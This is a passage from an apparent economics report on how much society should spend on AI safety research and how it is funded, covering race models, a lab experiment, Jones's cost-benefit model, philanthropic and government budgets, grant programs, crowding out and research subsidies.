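In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above it. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is high, they pace themselves, and the leader stops to let the threshold catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

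In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing more likely, because firms that stay at the threshold can advance as quickly as safety does, so they give up less by holding back. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research leads to a faster race. The two models differ in so many ways that neither settles the question, and a funder should not count on either response. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may still race despite faster safety progress if the hazard is low enough. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

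Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can either release a system now or test it first. An early release wins customers, which encourages haste. But it also shows whether the technology is safe, so a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's experience. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, compared with what would maximize their joint profit. At still higher risk, both wait, as they would if they cooperated. More precise testing, which many safety grants aim for, can make premature release either more or less likely. The model lets firms withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so it fits recoverable accidents better than a permanent loss of control.

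### An experiment on falling behind

These models all assume rational players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited people online, paired them as competing technology companies, and analyzed data from 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Each player received 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 unit if both chose Safe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

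A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

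The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that players who are behind choose Unsafe more often is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

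The setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt competitors and the public. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, not companies with boards and regulators. Every version of the game had the same competition, and no comparison group developed the technology alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the unsafe play the race caused.

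## How much society should spend, and how much it does

In the model of voluntary spending, the best amount of safety research for society was about $69 billion, but that figure came from illustrative assumptions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to base such assumptions on figures that governments already use. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much Americans alive today should pay to make it less dangerous.

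### Jones's model

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They estimate it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a slightly lower risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value Jones uses.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk that AI kills everyone is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. The US economy produces about $85,000 per person a year. If the risk arrives in 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably spend 5% to 10% of their income every year until then to avoid it. For comparison, Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

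The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it. In Jones's model, the probability of extinction is

δ(s) = (1 − φ) · δ0 + φ · δ0 · (1 − ξ)^(T·s)

where δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and s is the share of GDP spent each year. T·s is therefore total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ0 is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Jones chose the values of φ and ξ for illustration, since nobody has measured either.

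People should keep spending until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

The left side is what a person loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, V is the value of the person's remaining life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Jones also rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of the risk, the value of life in years of consumption, and the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If the risk is 1%, a life is worth 180 years of consumption, and a 1% rise in spending lowers risk by 0.01%, the ratio is 1.8%.

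The full model gives much larger numbers. The table shows Jones's results when one assumption at a time departs from the baseline.

| Assumption | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
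| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American, which triples the total value at stake.

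Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a starting risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%. The average was 18.4% when the simulations included one future generation and used the original range of risks.

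Spending nothing is optimal when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones finds that, with the other baseline values unchanged, spending nothing is optimal if the risk is 0.1%, or if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value.

### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's own arithmetic, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, and this spending would remove only a third of it.

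The error seems to be that Jones, in applying the condition for optimal spending, compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the cost of only one. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

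If the cost also covers all ten years, Jones's equations give optimal spending of zero in the baseline and in most of the simulations. Counting one future generation raises the baseline figure to about 2.7% of GDP. With no weight on future generations, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk reaches about 2.4%. The optimal share is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%.

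Jones calls a 1% risk conservative and notes that the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the corrected arithmetic, spending several percent of GDP is justified only if the risk is near those medians, unless one also counts future people or assumes that safety is cheaper.

### How much a dollar of safety research buys

The effectiveness of spending matters even more than the size of the risk, and people know less about it. US GDP is about $29 trillion a year, so Jones's baseline implies that removing 63% of the removable risk would cost about $42 trillion. In the earlier model of voluntary spending, the same reduction cost $10 billion. Even under the most optimistic assumption in Jones's simulations, where spending a year's GDP removes 99% of the removable risk, $1 trillion would remove only about 15%.

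With the $10 billion figure and Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best policy would be to spend about $7 billion a year, or 0.025% of GDP, for ten years. This would eliminate nearly all of the removable risk. Optimal spending is low when safety research is very effective, because a little is enough, and also when it is very ineffective, because it isn't worth the money. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, no level of effectiveness would justify spending more than about 2% of GDP a year.

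The right budget could therefore be zero, $7 billion or several hundred billion dollars a year, depending on a number that nobody has estimated from data. A government could still begin with a modest budget and learn from the results. Jones's model leaves out this option because people in it choose their spending only once.

### Objections to the risk and to the method

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at a conference. Lashkari praised its boldness, but *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* raises doubts. The risk from AI is more speculative than the pandemic, when people could see who was dying and what the restrictions cost, and it's less clear what society would be buying. Climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters than AI, yet the United States spends only about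 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on reducing or preventing it. When Lashkari made the comparison, all US investment in AI was about 1% of GDP, so Jones's lower figure would have meant spending about as much on making AI safe as on building it.

Lashkari also questions whether anyone can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. For instance, a requirement to test a model before release takes the tester's time and delays any benefits the model would bring, but Jones counts only direct spending.

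Lashkari also considers the case where nobody knows the probabilities. Some people then prefer to plan for the worst plausible case instead of an average, which could raise or lower the budget. They would spend more if the worst case is that the danger is high and research helps, but less if it is that research achieves nothing.

The survey figures are weak evidence. Lashkari lists biases that can affect such answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to framing, and quotes two critics. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer, regards the survey as part of a well-funded campaign to spread panic, though who paid for it doesn't settle whether its answers are right. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of its questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and would prefer a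 careful analysis of specific risks. Even Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more, acknowledge that machine-learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The 5% median they cite from a 2022 survey also covers permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, and a value of life based on deaths does not fit loss of power very well.

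Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or less can therefore accept Jones's whole approach and still reject large budgets, but they might support a smaller program if it removes enough risk for its cost.

### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley argue for such a program. They take a list of measures that the US government could fund and ask whether the benefits exceed the cost, rather than looking for the best possible budget. The list covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most $10 billion of that going to AI safety and governance.

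They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate a 17% risk of one over the next century, and about a 1% chance that it kills any given American in the next decade. Their calculation then goes as follows:

1. The measures lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so this saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
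3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes ten years later, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces that to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider this an advantage in a democracy, because voters would not accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which giving overwhelming weight to future people would require.

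The weakest step is the first, the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure only as a minimum that the measures would plausibly achieve, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. They don't say how much of the reduction would come from each of the three dangers. By their arithmetic, though, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The claim that a research program could achieve this is much more plausible than the claim that 15.8% of GDP is the right amount to spend.

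A program can pass this test and still be a poor use of money compared with the alternatives. A commenter raised a similar point on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarizing Jones's paper. The commenter pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million Jones uses as the value of a life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing US policymakers, who use such values for decisions about their own citizens.

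The comparison looks less extreme when it includes lives in every country, as it should for a global public good. Reducing the risk of an event that would kill 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's measures would then cost about $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if they reduced the risk by 0.5 points. Health charities would still save lives for less money and with far more certainty, so a donor who cares only about saving lives in the present generation has a reason to prefer them.

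### What philanthropists and governments spend

Charitable funding is the best-documented kind of AI safety funding. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, keeps an up-to-date *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which listed the main funders as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
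| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | about $17 million | about $53 million |
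| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some of the money is counted twice, because one funder gives through another. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally, and Macroscopic's plans include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," but it had not published a list of the grants by November. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target. Even so, charitable spending on AI safety seems to have grown a great deal in a year.

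This funding also depends on very few people. Coefficient, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided more than 70% of the 2025 total. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan points out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. It could shrink if their share prices fell or if they slowed development for safety's sake.

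Government spending is harder to total. Manifund mentions individual programs, such as the UK AI Security Institute's fund of over £27 million, which also includes money from companies and charities.

### What developers spend

Developers publish very little about their safety budgets. An exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which gives some information on how the company divides its compute. Safety work took up about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the company's own estimate for a single week, and the share could be quite different in other weeks or at other companies.

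Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who studies why a model gave a particular answer may cost the company more in salary than in chips. Safety's share of compute therefore probably understates its share of staff and money.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. If 6% of the training money had gone to safety, that would have been about $250 million before salaries, more than any charitable funder except Coefficient gave that year. In-house spending across the industry could easily exceed philanthropy, but developers have not released the figures needed to confirm this.

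Spending on AI capabilities is far larger than charitable spending on safety. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 27 times the expected charitable total for AI safety, though OpenAI also uses some of the compute for safety and to serve customers. Serving customers may take up only a minority of a developer's compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers.

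Whether current spending is too low depends on the standard. Charities alone will probably spend more in 2026 than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Spending could still be too low, because they tested whether a program was worth funding, not how much funding would be worthwhile. If safety research is as cheap as in the $7 billion example, charitable spending is about a quarter of the right amount, and developers may or may not be spending the rest. One percent of US GDP would be $290 billion, more than 150 times the charitable total.

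### Why the totals differ

Estimates of Coefficient's giving for 2025 vary with what is counted. Manifund's total of $409 million combines Coefficient's AI fund with its fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. The AI fund alone lists $324 million. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. Impatient_Longtermist estimated global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, far below Manifund's figure for 2025, perhaps partly because the definition was narrower.

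Within a company, the share devoted to safety also depends on the total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers publish audited accounts of their compute, and gives a hypothetical example in which capability research uses 64% of all compute, other research 4%, and the filters that screen a product's inputs and outputs another 4%. If the other research is all safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety gets 4% of its compute, about 6% of its research compute, or 8% of its compute with the filters included. Running the filters applies a safeguard but isn't research, so it shouldn't count toward the public good.

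The overlap between safety and capability research also makes any total uncertain. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that regulators could use to limit capability research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety. A funder who used their definition to measure safety research would get too low a total. A company classifying its own research would be tempted to count too much of it as safety, especially if the government subsidizes whatever the company calls safety.

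Counting publications is a way to measure safety research without company accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used a language model to estimate whether each was about safety. This method counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and it misses unpublished research. The companies' lists also aren't comparable, because Google DeepMind's is an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's are posts on their websites.

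## Public grants and public laboratories

Governments fund safety research directly by giving grants to researchers in universities, charities and companies, or by employing researchers in their own laboratories. Both are push funding, so the public bears most of the cost if a project finds nothing. They differ mainly in who chooses the research questions and who controls the results.

### How a grant works

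The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, launched a grant program called the Alignment Project in July 2025. Other governments, companies and charities contribute money. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the process:

1. The Institute publishes its research priorities. They include how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.
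2. Researchers propose projects, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget.
3. Reviewers judge whether each proposal is relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it.
4. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their plans with an expert adviser.
5. A panel that excludes those advisers assesses the full proposals. Each funder may also score them by its own criteria.
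6. The winners receive money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, and submit a final report.

The funder chooses the field, and the researcher chooses the question within it. The funder pays in arrears, so a university must cover its costs for a few weeks, but the payments depend on progress reports rather than a breakthrough.

Ownership and publication of results depend on the contract. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) explains that the charity, which also supports the Alignment Project, can award either a grant or a gift. A grant requires a signed agreement on matters such as intellectual property. A gift needs only a simple letter and usually less reporting, but it gives the funder less control over who can use the results. An earlier OpenAI grant program expected recipients to make their findings public. A government that wants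 to provide a public good has even more reason to require publication.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and the Institute announced 60 awards in February 2026. The fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average award was about £450,000.

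The projects vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can follow. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives and information shape an AI system's behavior, including what it should remember or forget. Researchers at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable. They will also test whether one of their changes speeds up training and improves performance, so their project could advance capabilities as well as safety.

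OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business belong to the coalition of funders. Their involvement may direct money toward methods that developers would use. It also lets a company keep its contribution away from research that might embarrass it, which is a good reason for such a fund to include public money.

The UK AI Security Institute had planned to take applications for another round in the summer of 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* page now says that applications are closed and that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. Interruptions like this make it hard for university groups to offer multi-year positions.

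### Public laboratories

In a public laboratory, the government chooses the questions and decides what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. A company may let such a laboratory test an unreleased model that it would not show to a university. In return, the company may want the findings kept confidential, and the public then benefits only if the company or a regulator acts on them.

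In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million (about $160 million) for the Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't divide this sum among testing, research and technical standards, so the share for alignment research is unknown. The money was part of a package of about £600 million, much of it for other kinds of protection. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) compares the package with Anthropic's operating expenses, which were more than $12 billion last year.

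The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress allocated $10 million for fiscal year 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year. An increase has some political support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would write the center into law and authorize its funding. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also said that the center could use more resources, FedScoop reports.

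But the White House wants to cut the agencies that would spend the money. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts the request for NIST at about $800 million, down from $1.85 billion, and the request for the National Science Foundation at about $4 billion, down from $8.75 billion. Congress rejected similar cuts the year before. It has not settled the 2027 budget, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A separate $5 billion federal pledge is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

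Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the institute supports the Alignment Project. The European Union funds many kinds of AI research through its Horizon Europe program. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, mostly in assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

The table sorts the main programs by purpose. The amounts cover different periods, so they don't add up to an annual total.

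| Program | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over £27 million | Alignment and control research |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Model testing, research and standards |
| US CAISI | $10 million for 2026 | Model testing and standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Safety research and testing |
| UK biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
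| UK cyber defense projects | £130 million | Finding weaknesses and blocking attacks |

Only the Alignment Project is devoted entirely to alignment and control research. Its first round equals about 2% of what charities expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Biosecurity and cyber defense protect people from some of the harm that AI systems could do, whether or not anyone solves alignment. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone else must work out how to fix it.

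### Does public money replace private money?

The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving money between two people who both contribute to a public good leaves the total unchanged, because the one who loses a dollar contributes a dollar less and the one who gains it contributes a dollar more. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended the result to government spending in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). If a government taxes contributors to fund the same good, they count the tax as part of their contribution and give that much less.

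Economists call this crowding out. In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's analysis, crowding out is incomplete if the tax takes more from some contributors than they would have given, because they cannot cut their contributions below zero. It is also incomplete if non-contributors pay part of the tax. Others then pay for some of the good, which leaves the contributors better off, and the contributors spend part of that gain on the good.

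In the earlier model of voluntary spending, public spending fully crowds out developers' own spending, whoever pays the tax, because developers respond only to the total spent. The table uses the same illustrative assumptions, including a 10% risk if nobody spends anything.

| Public research | Developers' research | Total | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16 billion | $16 billion | 2% |
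| $10 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | 2% |
| $16 billion | $0 | $16 billion | 2% |
| $30 billion | $0 | $30 billion | 0.5% |
| $69 billion | $0 | $69 billion | 0.01% |

The first $16 billion of public money only replaces what developers would have spent themselves, so it doesn't improve safety. The government must pay the full $69 billion to reach the level of spending society would choose, even though total spending rises by only $53 billion.

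Actual crowding out is probably much smaller than the model predicts. The model treats all safety research as interchangeable, but a developer can cut only work it had planned to do. Few companies would have hired economists to study what an AI system should forget. Companies also do safety research to attract staff and win customers, and a grant to a university serves neither purpose. They may not notice a program as small as the Alignment Project.

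Public research can also make private research more productive. Suppose a publicly funded discovery halves the cost of reducing risk, so that k in the model falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. Developers then spend about $11.5 billion instead of $16 billion, but the remaining risk falls from 2% to 1%. A drop in private spending therefore does not prove that a grant has failed.

Evidence from other fields is encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used changes in military research budgets to estimate how public research money affects private research spending in rich countries. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend roughly 5% more of their own money. Most of that research had commercial uses, however, and companies have less reason to build on work whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe.

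### More research or higher pay

A grant can also fail to produce more research if it mostly raises researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of trained scientists changes slowly. He found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, and estimated that studies which ignored this overstated the effect of the spending by 30% to 50%. Private employers had to pay the higher salaries too, so they could afford less research.

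The effect of extra funding depends heavily on how many more researchers higher pay attracts. Suppose the total budget for safety research rises by 20% and all of it is spent on salaries. If 1% higher pay attracts 0.5% more researchers, the field gets about 6% more researchers and pays each of them about 13% more. If 1% higher pay attracts 2% more researchers, the field gets about 13% more researchers and pays each of them about 6% more.

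The Alignment Project's applications are some evidence that people are available. The Institute turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted, even after the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million. But applicants may be interested without being skilled, and the program welcomed people new to the subject. It also drew in mathematicians and economists, which is a sensible way to avoid bidding for the same few specialists. But when a public laboratory hires a safety researcher from OpenAI, the total number of safety researchers grows only if OpenAI finds a replacement.

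Short grants do little to enlarge the field. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the Institute funds directly and six to 24 months for the program in general. Applicants complained that starting within two weeks of signing left no time to recruit. Grants on those terms mostly pay for the time of people who already have research jobs.

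The size of a grant and its recipient also matter. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared small technology companies that ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a US Department of Energy grant. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and revenue. Second grants of up to $1 million did much less. The first grants worked best for firms that were short of money, apparently because they paid for prototypes that reassured investors.

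Howell's results support small, early grants to safety start-ups, but not to frontier developers, which can already raise billions. Howell also measured commercial success, which is a poor guide to whether a project makes AI safer. Grant programs could use the same method by tracking the proposals that narrowly miss out on funding. One round of 101 proposals is too small for a precise answer, but several rounds might be enough.

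### Computing power and access to models

Many safety experiments require training or running large models, which university budgets rarely cover. The Alignment Project offers its recipients cloud computing as well as cash. According to the advocacy group ARI, a US funding bill provided $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and data.

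In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power over five years for AI safety and security research in Britain. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the pledge will support work at Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Imperial College on the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defenses against real-world threats. British cloud companies will supply the computing, but Nvidia has not yet settled which companies or what terms.

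If renting an advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour, for example, $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running continuously. That is plenty for experiments on small and medium-sized models, but far fewer chips than developers use to train their largest ones. Researchers' salaries would also need separate funding.

Some public AI funding may go to research that isn't about safety. In June, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced £60 million for two AI laboratories led by Oxford and UCL, apparently the same ones that Nvidia is supporting. One will build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without huge data centers. Both projects are mainly capability research, and their success could give many more people access to powerful systems. A donor who wants to pay for safety would need to attach conditions to particular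 projects.

Researchers also need access to the models. Anyone can study a model whose developer has published its weights, but the results may not apply to the most capable systems, whose developers usually keep the weights private. Outsiders can pay to question these systems, but that doesn't let them examine their internal workings, which interpretability research requires, or test unreleased versions.

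Britain has no major AI developer of its own (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, 2026), so it depends on foreign companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the £165 million of public money for the whole initiative. The credits cost the companies less than their face value if they have spare computing power. The credits also make the laboratory dependent on its donors, which would be a bigger problem if its job were to test their models.

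### When AI systems do the research

AI systems are starting to take over some of the work that grants pay people to do. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97%, and the humans by 23%. The experiment covered a single problem with a measurable score, which many alignment questions lack. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless expect to automate AI research fully by 2028.

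If they are right, the main limit on safety research will shift from people to computing power. Goolsbee's problem would then be less serious for public funders, because more of each extra dollar would buy research. A large grant program can raise pay in a field with few specialists, but it would barely affect the price of computing, because developers already buy so much of it.

Developers would still have an advantage, because they can use their best models before anyone else. A university with plenty of chips but only last year's model would in effect have a less able research staff. Governments that want independent safety research may therefore have to negotiate early access to models as well as pay for computing. They may also have to make sure that recipients don't use either for capability research.

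People would still have to choose the problems and decide which results to trust, especially if the system doing the research might be misaligned. Demand for such people could even grow as AI systems produce more results that need checking. Training them takes years, so governments would need to start paying for it well before automated research arrives.

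## Paying developers to do more safety research

In the model of voluntary spending, government-funded research displaces developers' research dollar for dollar because it doesn't change what a developer pays for its own next experiment. A subsidy lowers that price. With a 25% tax credit, a developer that spends $1 million on qualifying research owes $250,000 less tax, so the research costs it $750,000. A company that owes no tax gains nothing unless the government pays the credit in cash, as Britain has done for small firms without profits. A matching grant adds a fixed amount to each dollar the developer spends, and a one-for-one match is the same as a 50% subsidy. A compute credit gives the developer free or discounted time on chips, which favors projects that need many chips over projects that mostly need people. If chips make up 40% of a project's cost, halving their price makes the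 project 20% cheaper.

Most rich countries already have tax schemes through which they could subsidize safety research. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that 33 of its 38 members offered tax relief on research spending in 2025, up from 19 in 2000. American companies can choose between a 20% credit and a 14% one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). But these schemes also make capability research cheaper, so a safety credit shifts the balance toward safety only by the amount it adds to the existing relief.

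### The rate society would choose

Suppose the government pays a share z of every dollar of safety research. A developer now stops spending when its last dollar lowers its own expected loss by only 1 − z dollars:

V · p(S)/k = 1 − z.

Society would want spending to continue until the last dollar lowers everyone's expected loss by one dollar. If W is society's total loss in a catastrophe, that happens when

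W · p(S)/k = 1.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

1 − z = V/W.

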